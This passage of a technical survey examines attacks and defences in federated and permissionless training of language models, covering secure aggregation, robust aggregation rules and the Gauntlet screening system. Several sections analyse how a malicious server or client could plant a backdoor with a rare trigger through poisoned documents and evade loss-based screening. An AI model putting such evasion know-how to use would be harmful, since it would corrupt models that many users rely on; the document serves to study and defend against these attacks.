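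Zhu and colleagues claim a success rate of nearly 100% in their abstract. Across medical, mental-health and legal questions, the rate for Llama and Qwen models ranged from 75 to 100% with full fine-tuning or rank-1,024 adapters. For Llama with rank-512 adapters, it was 72 to 75%. They focused on these high ranks because the clients' training was unstable at rank 256 or below, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on the hospitals' rank-4 adapters.

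The attack required little computation from the server. In one set of tests, it succeeded 90 to 100% of the time when the server reconstructed examples from only 5% of the updates. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, did not stop the attack in federations of four and six clients. When the clients added noise, the backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered questions. With full fine-tuning, the noise alone lowered the quality score of ordinary answers from 7.69 to 3.69.

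### Why robust aggregation does not help

All the clients in these experiments were honest. Krum and the median limit what malicious clients can do to the combined update, but the server runs them. A malicious server can skip the rule, or apply it correctly and then change the result. It can do this whether six or all ten of the hospitals are honest.

Robust aggregation can help a curious server. Krum compares the clients' updates individually, so the server must be able to read each one. The server needs these individual updates to reconstruct a particular client's text.

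Clients could instead require proof that the server combined the updates correctly. Zhu and colleagues mention cryptographic protocols for this, but warn that they are still resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. Such a proof would expose the extra training that plants the advertisement, but it would not stop a server from studying the updates it receives or supplying a tampered model at the start.

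### What clients can do themselves

TriShield, Wei's defence against NeuroImprint, runs entirely on the client and has three parts:

1. Before training, the client checks the adapter for rows that are nearly constant or nearly identical to one another, and resets them to random values.
2. It runs a few practice steps on public text without changing the adapter. These steps alter the internal state of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which keeps a running average of past gradients. The server does not know this state, so it can no longer calculate the private text from the update.
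3. After training, it removes every part of the update that lies outside the directions in which public text would move the adapter.

Wei reports that TriShield reduced NeuroImprint's recovery rate to zero on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, without reducing accuracy. He also claims to prove that, with TriShield, the update contains no information about any single training example.

The proof assumes that the private information lies entirely outside the directions the third step keeps. This may be true of NeuroImprint's planted neurons, but TIGER recovers text from ordinary gradients, which also train the model for its task. A server that knows about TriShield could try to hide the leak in the directions the client keeps. Wei argues that such a leak could not identify a single example, but does not prove it.

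The claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy depends on a similar assumption, that public text moves the adapter in every direction the client's task requires. With 32 public examples, the third step kept only 12% of the gradient. Wei suggests using extracts from Wikipedia, but these may not cover what a model has to learn from discharge notes.

Each client can fine-tune the finished model on its own data before using it, which Zhu and colleagues list as a possible defence against a backdoor. In their attack, the server plants the backdoor at the very end of training because further honest training would probably weaken it. Local fine-tuning would add honest training after the attack.

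A hospital with 10,000 notes has only a tenth as many clean examples as Souly and colleagues used to nearly remove a backdoor by fine-tuning, although it could train on its notes repeatedly. It also has no simple way to confirm that the backdoor is gone, because it does not know the trigger. Fine-tuning until the model's behaviour changes substantially might remove more of the backdoor, but could also remove some of what the model learned from the other nine hospitals. Local fine-tuning also cannot protect the hospital's notes, because the hospital has already sent its updates to the server.

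## Screening updates that the server cannot read

The ten hospitals could use secure aggregation to stop the contractor from reading their individual updates. But the median, Krum and most of the other defences described so far need to compare those updates. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between privacy and robustness. Hiding the updates protects patients' notes from the server but also hides a malicious hospital's update.

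### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol that most later work builds on. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the results.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result (arithmetic modulo 100). A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 50, and B and C share 70.

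- A sends 3 + 20 + 50 = 73.
- B sends 5 − 20 + 70 = 55.
- C sends 4 − 50 − 70 = −116, which is 84 modulo 100.

The three messages add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the correct sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the client's value is.

Real updates are long lists of fractions, so clients first convert them to whole numbers in a fixed range. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the design to recordings of brain activity, uses arithmetic modulo 2³². Each pair of clients derives a short shared seed from their public keys and expands it into a mask as long as the update, so they never need to send the mask.

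If C drops out before sending its message, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. The server gets 73 + 55 = 128, or 28, instead of 8. To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every client. Any $t$ shares can rebuild the key, while fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. With $t$ shares, the server can rebuild C's key and remove the leftover masks.

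A dishonest server could use this recovery step to read C's value by claiming that C had dropped out, rebuilding C's masks and subtracting them from the 84 that C had sent. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of it too. For each client, the server may ask the others for shares of the key (if the client dropped out) or of the private mask (if it did not). An honest client never reveals both for the same client.

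### How many clients may collude or drop out

An honest-but-curious server reports the same dropouts to every client, so privacy requires only that the number of clients colluding with it stay below the threshold $t$.

A malicious server may send different clients different lists of survivors. Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which clients sign the list they received, and they reveal shares only if at least $t$ clients have signed the same one. To get two contradictory lists accepted, the server needs $2t$ signatures. An honest client signs only one list, but each of the $n_C$ colluding clients can sign both, so the server can collect at most $n + n_C$. The protocol is safe if

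$$2t > n + n_C .$$

It also needs $t$ clients to stay until the end, so a higher threshold tolerates more colluding clients but fewer dropouts. The table applies this to ten clients and a malicious server.

| Threshold $t$ | Clients that may drop out | Clients that may collude | Fewest honest updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

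Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold just above $n/2$ if the server acts alone and just above $2n/3$ if it may collude with clients, which gives 6 and 7 here. The table shows that privacy does not strictly require an honest majority of clients. A federation of phones needs one because many phones drop out. *FederBoost* (2020), a protocol for training decision trees, assumes that its clients are large organisations that never drop out, so it can use a much simpler form of secure aggregation. The hospitals could make nearly the same assumption.

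The last column matters because the guarantee covers only what the server learns beyond the sum. With an honest-but-curious server and a threshold of 6, the guarantee formally allows five colluding clients. If four of the five honest clients drop out, the sum of the honest updates is a single hospital's update.

Protection against a malicious server also requires a reliable way for clients to check each other's identities. Otherwise, the server could pretend to be the other nine hospitals, collect all of the tenth's shares and read its update. Hospitals under contract can exchange keys in advance, but phones have to rely on a third party that registers them.

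These guarantees assume that the adversary cannot break the cryptography. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a scheme without this assumption. To withstand a server that colludes with up to $T$ clients, each client must generate $T + 1$ random numbers for every parameter in its update, and at least $T + 1$ clients must stay until the end.

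Secure aggregation is practical for LoRA adapters. If the hospitals put rank-4 adapters on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each update has about 2.1 million parameters. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, a hospital that sends these as 16-bit numbers would transmit about 1.25 times as much data as it would without masks. Dropouts slow the server much more. In their tests with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, it needed about 5 seconds when no clients dropped out and almost 7 minutes when 30% did.

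### What a malicious client gains

Suppose C is malicious and uses the value 40 instead of 4. It now sends 20 instead of 84. The two numbers look equally random, and the server gets a sum of 48 without being able to tell whether anything is wrong or which client caused the change. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check the clients' inputs. They expect the server to notice an obviously broken sum and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that only doubles its values would be hard to detect.

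A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that its update is shorter than some limit without revealing the update. This would make norm bounding possible again. In 2017, one such proof required more resources than the rest of the protocol. The proofs have since become more efficient, but they are still slow for large updates. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) tested RoFL, a system of this kind, on a model with 818,000 parameters. RoFL took 4,742 seconds and 11.4 gigabytes of communication.

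Each proof also covers only one client's update, while Krum and the median compare updates from different clients. Choi and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence and controlled 10 of 100 clients. Norm bounding, which checks each update separately, left an image classifier with at most 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a check that used several clients' data kept accuracy at 73%.

### Who has to be honest instead

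To compare updates that no single party can read, a protocol has to rely on somebody other than an ordinary server. According to Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, in *Mario*, earlier protocols with several servers either screened updates only if the servers followed the protocol, or resisted malicious servers without screening anything. Four newer protocols try to do both, each with its own assumptions:

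- **DP2Guard**, by Han, Li and colleagues (2025), splits every update between two servers.
- **SLVR**, by Choi and colleagues, splits updates between several computing parties, which test each one on other clients' data.
- **PRoVeFL**, by Kasyap and colleagues, lets two or more servers calculate with encrypted updates.
- **VFEFL**, by Cai, Han and Meng (2025), uses a single server and a form of encryption that lets it compute only certain functions of the updates.

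| Protocol | Servers or computing parties | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| DP2Guard | Both servers follow the protocol and do not collude; over two thirds of the nodes of a blockchain are honest | At most half are malicious |
| SLVR | More than half are honest | About 10% are malicious |
| PRoVeFL | At least one is honest | As many honest clients as the chosen aggregation rule needs |
| VFEFL | The only server follows the protocol and has clean data | At least two are honest |

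"Honest majority" therefore means different things in different rows. DP2Guard requires most clients to be honest, while SLVR requires this of the computing parties. If the contractor runs both DP2Guard servers, nine honest hospitals cannot protect their notes. In PRoVeFL, an honest server cannot protect the model if six hospitals are malicious and the aggregation rule is Krum.

It is also hard to check that two servers do not collude, because they can exchange data without leaving a trace in the protocol. The hospitals would have to choose operators with different interests, perhaps the contractor and a university.

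DP2Guard may need more trust than the paper states. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. In the paper's overview, the first server subtracts the average of the parts it holds from each part and passes the results to the second server, which looks for unusual updates. But the second server can do the same with its own parts and add the two sets of results together. The randomness then cancels, and the server learns how far each client's update lies from the average. For clients with values of 3, 5 and 4, it would learn −1, +1 and 0. Once the new model reveals that the average is 4, the server can work out all three values. If the protocol works as the overview describes, an honest-but-curious second server could read every update without collusion.

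SLVR avoids this by keeping the results of its checks secret. Clients split both their updates and a sample of their training data among the computing parties. For each client, the parties draw a committee of $2m_c + 1$ clients, where $m_c$ is the number of malicious clients, so most of the committee is honest. They calculate how much the client's update improves accuracy on each member's data, discard the extreme scores and average the rest. The parties then combine the updates with the best averages into the new model, without any party learning which updates were selected.

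With ten malicious clients among 100, each committee has 21 members, so at least 11 are honest. Choi and colleagues tested this only on image classifiers. Checking accuracy on ordinary inputs would probably also miss the malicious hospital's backdoor.

VFEFL does not need an honest majority of clients because its server checks updates against clean data. It still needs two honest clients for privacy, since if only one were honest, the others could collude to work out its update from the sum. Clean data would be hard to get in a hospital setting, because the server would need realistic discharge letters that no hospital has supplied.

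### PRoVeFL step by step

PRoVeFL has the weakest requirement for servers, because only one of them has to be honest. With two servers and Krum as the aggregation rule, a round works as follows:

1. The servers create a public key for encryption. Each holds one part of the secret key, so they can decrypt only together. They also create a random number $r$ in encrypted form, which neither of them knows.
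2. Each client cuts its update into two halves, multiplies them by the encrypted $r$ and sends one half to each server. It also publishes a commitment to every parameter, a number that fixes the parameter's value and is meant to hide it.
3. For each pair of clients, the servers subtract one encrypted update from the other and square the result, without decrypting the updates.
4. They decrypt the squared differences together. Each server checks the other's results against the commitments, and an honest server stops the protocol if a check fails.
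5. The servers add up the squared differences and apply Krum as usual.

The decrypted distances are all too large by the same factor, $r^2$, so their order does not change and Krum selects the same client. For example, if $r$ is 7, the squared distances between the values 3, 5 and 4 are 196, 49 and 49 instead of 4, 1 and 1.

Having at least one honest server is enough for privacy and correct results, but it doesn't ensure that training finishes. Every server has to help with decryption, so any one of them can halt the protocol.

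Krum is also an odd choice for a protocol that hides updates, since it outputs one client's whole update, which everyone who receives the new model can work out. Over 100 rounds, each of the ten hospitals would have its update exposed ten times on average. A rule that averages several updates, such as the trimmed mean, avoids this.

The commitments look like a more serious weakness. A client commits to a parameter $u$ by publishing $g^u$, where $g$ is a public number. The calculation takes place in a group where a large random exponent is hard to recover, but a parameter rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could calculate $g^u$ for all of them and look for a match. The usual remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each commitment. The protocol as Kasyap and colleagues describe it does not do this, so its privacy proof seems to assume more than the commitments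 provide.

With two servers and 100,000 parameters, Krum needed 0.11 gigabytes of communication for ten clients and 26 gigabytes for 200, because the number of pairs of updates it compares grows with the square of the number of clients. The trimmed mean needed 5.9 gigabytes for 200 clients. Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL runs up to 100 times faster than one earlier system and 10 times faster than another, but that comparison used a simple limit on update size rather than Krum.

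The largest model tested was a recurrent network with 818,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare's plays. The hospitals' adapters would have about 2.1 million. If communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, Krum would need to transfer about 2.3 gigabytes per round for ten hospitals, which is manageable. Fine-tuning all 8 billion parameters would require almost 9,000 gigabytes per round.

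Verification could be a bigger obstacle. The servers must check every parameter for each of the 45 pairs of hospitals. This takes about 94 million checks per round, each involving a slow cryptographic operation. Kasyap and colleagues state that the amount of computation does not depend on the number of clients, but their description of the protocol has the servers repeat the check for every pair. PRoVeFL might therefore work for small LoRA adapters, though nobody has shown this, but it is far from able to handle a full language model.

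### Ruling out some attacks in advance

A protocol needs fewer resources if its threat model excludes the attacks that take the most resources to stop. *WW-FL* (Marx, Wehrle and colleagues, 2023) does this by moving training from clients to servers. Clients split their data among a group of nearby servers, which train a model together without seeing the data. A further group of servers combines the models from different regions. A malicious client can supply bad data but cannot write its own update, so Marx and colleagues consider a lighter version of the trimmed mean sufficient.

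The system enforces this restriction instead of assuming it, but the clients have to trust the servers more. In the prototype, two servers must follow the protocol without colluding, and a trusted third party supplies them with random numbers. Hospitals may also face a legal problem because the data leaves the client, even though it leaves only in unreadable parts.

The approach is also slow. One round of training for LeNet, a small image classifier, took just under five minutes with ten clients, and a model with billions of parameters would take far longer. The restriction also helps less with language models, because poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor or remove safe behaviour.

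*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen et al., 2025) lets a client prove later that it took part in training, for example to claim a share of the model's profits. It assumes an honest-but-curious server and malicious clients that try to claim work they did not do, and it excludes poisoning. Because nobody has to inspect the updates, FedPoP can use existing secure aggregation unchanged and adds only about a second per round. This scope is sensible for a protocol about ownership, but a client that poisoned the model could obtain the same proof as one that helped to improve it.

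### Why privacy and robustness cost more together

Secure aggregation does not stop the finished model from revealing something about the notes, so the hospitals may also want differential privacy. If they do not trust the server, each has to add noise to its own update before sending it, which makes malicious updates harder to recognise.

Suppose each client adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ parameters. If all $n$ clients are honest, the noise partly cancels in the average, leaving noise with an expected squared length of $d\sigma^2/n$. For ten hospitals, this is $0.1\,d\sigma^2$.

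With malicious clients, the server needs a robust rule, whose squared error may be as large as κ times the variance of the honest updates. That variance now includes about $d\sigma^2$ of noise. If three of the ten hospitals are malicious, κ is at least 0.75, so the noise can add $0.75\,d\sigma^2$ to the best possible guarantee of this kind. Adding clients would reduce the error that noise causes in a plain average, but it would not reduce this term if 30% of the clients were still malicious. Combining noise with a robust rule therefore adds error that neither would add alone.

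In the slides for *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah and colleagues call this a "coupled hardness", citing their 2023 paper *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They argue that it justifies weaker threat models, and compare four of them by how close they come to the accuracy possible with a trusted server:

- **A trusted server** adds the noise itself, once, after combining the updates. This needs the least noise.
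- **A trusted shuffler** mixes up the clients' messages so that the server does not know who sent which. It comes almost as close as a trusted server.
- **An adversary with limited computing power** allows the clients to use cryptography, with a similar result.
- **Shared randomness** between pairs of clients comes near the same accuracy with almost no cryptography.

The 2025 work develops the last option. Each pair of clients shares random noise, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, and each client also adds a little noise of its own. The shared noise cancels in the sum, as the masks do in secure aggregation. But the noise is limited in size, so the server can still compare the noisy updates and apply a robust rule.

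Allouah and colleagues warn that the shared noise makes the system more vulnerable to malicious clients, because it increases the differences between honest updates and so makes malicious ones harder to detect. They use a rule that examines all parameters at once instead of one at a time. This can help because the noise spreads evenly over all directions, while malicious updates must share a direction to do much damage. They also use momentum to reduce the variation between rounds.

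The privacy of this method depends on the other clients as well as the server. If a hospital's partners give the server the random numbers they share with the hospital, the server can subtract that noise. If all nine partners did so, only the hospital's own small amount of noise would be left to protect its notes.

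## Training without an honest majority of clients

Most of the defences described so far fail once half of the clients are malicious, because a server that has only the updates cannot distinguish the honest half from the malicious half. One way around this is to give the server other data for judging the updates, such as the clean data in VFEFL or the labelled examples used for the Safe-FedLLM probe. The other is to design the system so that the server never has to identify the honest clients.

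### Clean data on the server

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset as a client would and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a weight equal to the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, or zero if the similarity is negative:

$$\tau_k = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big).$$

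It then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k \tau_k}\sum_k \tau_k \,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\,\Delta_k .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Two of the five clients are honest.

| Client | Update | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
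| Honest B | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Malicious C | (−10, 0) | 0 | – |
| Malicious D | (−6, 8) | 0 | – |
| Malicious E | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Plain averaging would give (−1.52, 3.08), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. Although most of the clients are malicious, FLTrust ignores C and D and gives (0.75, 0.22), close to the (0.8, 0) that the two honest clients would produce alone.

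An attacker can get around the rule as client E does, with an update that points partly in the server's direction. The update keeps most of its weight, and its other component raises the second parameter. If C and D sent the same update as E, the result would be (0.69, 0.42). The server's data don't favor moving the second parameter in either direction. The same is true of a language model's response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

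An honest client can also lose its weight. For example, if a children's hospital's notes produce an update at right angles to the server's, the hospital gets a weight of zero, the same as a client whose update points in the opposite direction.

Zeno++ (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020) uses clean data held by the server to estimate how much each update would lower the loss. It subtracts a penalty for large updates and accepts an update if the result exceeds a threshold. It tests each update separately, so the number of other malicious clients does not matter. But an update that lowers the loss on the server's data can have a different effect on inputs that the data does not contain.

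Both methods assume that the server's data are clean and similar to the clients'. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MUDGUARD*, object that a server with such data defeats the purpose of federated learning. As with VFEFL, this objection is serious for hospitals but much weaker if the training text is public.

### Separating clients without judging them

Wang and colleagues propose MUDGUARD, a system that needs neither clean data nor an honest majority of clients. It sorts clients into groups with similar updates and averages each group separately. If six of ten hospitals are malicious and the grouping separates them from the four honest ones, the honest hospitals receive the average of only their own updates, and the server does not need to know which group is honest.

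In each round, several servers work together on updates that none of them can read:

1. Each client reduces its update to signs, which say only whether each parameter should rise or fall. It splits these into random-looking parts and sends one part to each server.
2. The servers calculate the similarity of every pair of clients, which gives each client a list of its similarities to all the others.
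3. They compare these lists and group clients whose lists are close together, using a clustering method called DBSCAN. A client with no close neighbours remains outside every group.
4. They average the updates within each group and return the result only to its members, who can check that the servers added the updates correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested MUDGUARD on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged about 0.8% below that of plain averaging without an attack, and backdoors worked on 0 to 5% of triggered inputs, even when the attack was designed with MUDGUARD in mind. For an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a round took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for unprotected training.

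Instead of an honest majority of clients, the method assumes an honest majority of servers, so with three servers, only one may be malicious. It also assumes that honest updates are more like each other than like malicious ones. Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable distance threshold keeps poisoning clients out of the honest group, but the proof assumes that honest and malicious updates both follow normal distributions. They acknowledge that an honest client with unusual data may end up alone. That client is safe from the attackers but gets nothing from the federation.

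The second assumption is doubtful for language models. In the *FedGraph* experiments, honest clients trained on different texts and often disagreed with each other more than the malicious clients did. Grouping by similarity could then put each honest hospital in its own group and leave the attackers as the only group that works together.

An attacker can also try to stay in the honest group. A slower version of MUDGUARD compares whole updates instead of only their signs. Wang and colleagues describe its similarity measure as reflecting both direction and size, but under their formula, multiplying an update by ten doesn't change its similarity to any other update. A client could therefore add a small backdoor to an ordinary update, scale up the result and remain in the group. Sending only signs prevents the scaling, but a client could still add the small backdoor.

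A malicious client that behaves honestly also joins the honest group. Wang and colleagues consider this a benefit because the client contributes a useful update. But the client also receives the group's average in every round and can search it for private data, so they have clients add noise to their updates.

Training produces a separate model for each group. This suits ten hospitals that each want a model for their own use, because each can keep the one it receives. An organisation that wants to publish a single model would still have to choose one, and it could not use group size to decide if most clients might be malicious.

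### Returning several candidates

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) assume that a fraction α of the data is good, where α may be well below one half, and that the rest may be anything. No method can then guarantee a single accurate answer, but it may be possible to return a short list that includes one. They call this list-decodable learning.

A simplified version for one round of training shows why the list can be short. Suppose at least four of the ten hospitals are honest and all honest updates lie within distance $r$ of each other. The server looks for any four updates within $r$ of each other, sets them aside as a group, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it finds no more groups. Since each group uses four of the ten updates, there can be at most two groups.

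At least one of the two groups contains an honest update, because otherwise all four honest updates would be left over and the server would have grouped them too. Every update in that group lies within $r$ of an honest update in it, which lies within $r$ of the honest average. The server can therefore return one update from each group, and at least one of them will be within $2r$ of the honest average. For a general α, the returned list has at most $1/\alpha$ entries.

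Someone then has to choose a candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues propose a second framework, semi-verified learning, which uses a small amount of trusted data to make the choice. A hospital could similarly test the candidates on its own notes and discard any model that writes bad letters. Like other tests on ordinary inputs, this would probably miss a backdoor.

If the server kept both candidates after every round and trained each one further, it could have $2^{100}$ models after 100 rounds. To avoid this, it would have to choose one after each round or apply the method to the training as a whole. Charikar and colleagues' theorems cover whole learning problems, but they require a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, and a language model's loss is not convex.

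### Gauntlet step by step

Clean data are easy to obtain in open pre-training because the coordinator can use the same public text as the clients. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest run of this kind so far, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Clients didn't need approval to join, but each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger), coordinated the run and paid clients in cryptocurrency.

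The run relied on a screening system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain it in detail for an earlier run with 1.2 billion parameters. A participant called a validator tests the clients' updates and decides which ones count. A round works as follows:

1. **Training.** Each client receives a share of the text. In the 72-billion-parameter run, it trained for 30 steps and uploaded a compressed update to online storage that all the other clients could read.
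2. **Quick checks.** The validator checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format. It also compares a few parameters with its own copy of the model, to see whether the client has fallen behind. In the earlier run, each failure cut the client's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row left about 24% of it.
3. **Loss test.** The validator applies a scaled-down version of one client's update to the current model and measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after.
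4. **Copying test.** It repeats the loss test on the text assigned to that client. A client that trained on this text should improve the model more there than on other text.
5. **Ranking.** It compares the clients tested in the same round and updates a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.
6. **Selection.** The clients with the best scores contribute to the shared model, up to 20 of them per round in the 72-billion-parameter run.
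7. **Scaling.** Before averaging, the system scales the selected updates to their median length. If four updates have lengths between 0.9 and 1.2 and a fifth has a length of 50, the fifth shrinks to the length of the middle one.

In the notation used earlier, where $w_t$ is the shared model and $\Delta_k$ the client's update, the loss test calculates

$$s_k(D) = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \beta \Delta_k, D),$$

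where $D$ is the sample of text and β a small number. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. This is close to the test in Zeno++, but Gauntlet uses the scores to rank clients and has no fixed threshold. Lidin and colleagues (2025) found that the same client's score could change a great deal from one round to the next, while the order of the clients was more stable.

The copying test is necessary because every client can read the others' updates. A client could download a good update and submit it as its own, or register twice and send the same update both times. The validator keeps a running average, μ, of whether the client did better on its assigned text (+1) or on other text (−1):

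$$\mu_k \leftarrow \gamma \mu_k + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(s_k(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s_k(D_{\text{random}})\big).$$

If an honest client does better on its assigned text nine times out of ten, its μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A client that copies another client's update does better on its assigned text only about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. A client's final score is μ times its long-term rating.

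Payment depends on the square of the score's distance above the lowest score. If this distance grows in proportion to computing power, an owner of ten GPUs would earn 10² = 100 units by registering them as one client and 10 × 1² = 10 units by registering them as ten. This makes splitting hardware among many clients unprofitable, but it does not stop someone who is willing to lose money.

### An adversary who wants to be paid

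Gauntlet tests for clients that try to earn tokens without doing the work, whether by copying, registering duplicates, skipping their assigned text or sending nothing useful. Payment is a reasonable way to influence such clients, because they stop cheating when honest training pays better.

The evidence that this works is fairly good. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues (2025), a client that trained on twice as much text was soon rated higher than an ordinary one, and a client's rating dropped when it fell three rounds behind. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a model trained centrally for the same number of steps. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on some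 other tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% and Llama scored 84.3%.

These results show that a model can become good even when anyone can help train it. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody knows how many of the clients were malicious. In each round of the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The others may have been slow, faulty, dishonest or ranked too low.

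An adversary who wants to plant a backdoor is willing to pay for computing power, so losing tokens does not deter it. It can also train honestly for weeks to build up a good rating, and the tokens it earns pay for part of the attack. Once it is selected, its update makes up about 6% of the average (one client in 17), far more than the share of one phone among thousands.

Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour altogether, and that a client may do damage before its score falls. The second problem is possible because the validator does not run the loss test on every update. In the earlier run, it could test five clients per round. If it picks five of 25 clients at random, a given update has an 80% chance of not being tested.

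Scaling by the median length limits what one such update can do, but it again requires an honest majority, now among the selected clients. If half of the 20 selected clients suddenly send enormous updates, the median length becomes enormous too. Ten clients would need 80 GPUs, at the expected minimum of eight each. They would also have to outrank most of the honest clients first. This makes the attack harder, but it may still be within reach of a company or a government.

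### Would the loss test notice a rare trigger?

A loss test on ordinary text would probably not reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one of every ten million documents and the validator tests each update on 1,000 documents, the chance that the sample contains the trigger is about one in 10,000.

Even then, it would hardly affect the result. If each document has 2,048 tokens and the backdoor raises the loss by 5 on 20 of them, the average loss over the whole sample rises by only 0.00005. That is too small to stand out when scores vary so much between rounds.

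The copying test does not prevent the attack either. The attacker can train on all its assigned text and add poisoned documents of its own. Gauntlet allows clients to use extra text because it is partly meant to reward clients who find ways to improve the model faster. Training on the poisoned documents may slightly lower the attacker's rank, but the attacker can make up for this by using more GPUs.

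An attacker could need only a small amount of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the Covenant-72B run, a client trained on 192 text sequences per step, or 5,760 per round. If each document fills one sequence, 250 documents are 4% of one client's text in a single round. Even if averaging with 16 other clients meant the attacker needed 17 times as many, the 4,250 documents would be only 0.7% of that client's text over 100 rounds.

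These figures are only a rough guide, because Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally and none was as large as Covenant-72B. Clients in the Covenant-72B run also sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in their updates, rounded to two bits each. This compression might remove a faint backdoor, but clients saved what they did not send and added it to later updates, so it might only delay the backdoor. An attacker that writes its own update could also put the backdoor in the values it sends.

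The tests of Gauntlet described above provide no direct evidence about backdoors. No client in the 2025 simulations tried to plant one, and nobody can tell from HellaSwag or MMLU scores whether a client did so during a real run. A useful experiment would have one client train on its assigned text plus varying amounts of poisoned text, and would measure both the client's rank and how often the trigger works in the finished model. The rank matters because the attack succeeds only if the client stays among those selected.

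The test could even favour a backdoor that an outsider has planted in the public text. The validator draws its samples from that text, so some may contain poisoned examples. An update that has learned the backdoor would then score slightly better than one that has not.

Later training might remove the backdoor. The Covenant-72B team itself fine-tuned the finished model on 14.8 billion tokens to produce a chatbot, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such fine-tuning may not be enough to remove it.

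### Checking people, machines or calculations

Lidin and colleagues (2026) contrast Covenant-72B with two earlier large runs over the internet that accepted only participants on an approved list. INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 groups of GPUs, and Psyche Consilience trained one with 40 billion parameters. The threat model for these two runs is closer to that of the ten hospitals. Approval keeps out fake clients but, like the hospitals' contracts, does not guarantee that every participant is honest.

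The project that trained Pluralis-8B, published in July 2026, checked the participants' machines and software instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped to train this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. A service called the Authorizer admitted nodes that had enough memory and a fast enough connection and ran an unmodified copy of the training software. At most 60 outside nodes could take part at once.

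The model was split into seven consecutive stages, and each node held only one. Outsiders could join the five middle stages, where they received numbers that earlier stages had computed from the text. An outside node therefore could not attack by training on poisoned documents. It would have to alter its part of the model or the numbers it passed on.

Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters, weighted by the number of training samples each had processed since the last average. Each node counted its own samples, so a node that reported a high number would gain influence, like the client that claimed 9,000 examples. A middle stage had about 15 nodes. Pluralis, the company behind the run, operated four of them, and outsiders operated the rest.

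The main protection against such manipulation is therefore the check that clients run unmodified software. The Authorizer rejected some modified clients, but a computer's owner has a good deal of control over what its software reports. Trusted execution environments, like those Google uses for its keyboard models, would make a remote check much more convincing.

Avraham and colleagues tested the averaging by switching nodes off partway through, and it recovered within a few rounds. The training system in *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) is also designed to survive crashes of this kind. A crashed node sends nothing, whereas a malicious one may send plausible but harmful numbers, so tolerance of crashes does not imply tolerance of malicious nodes.

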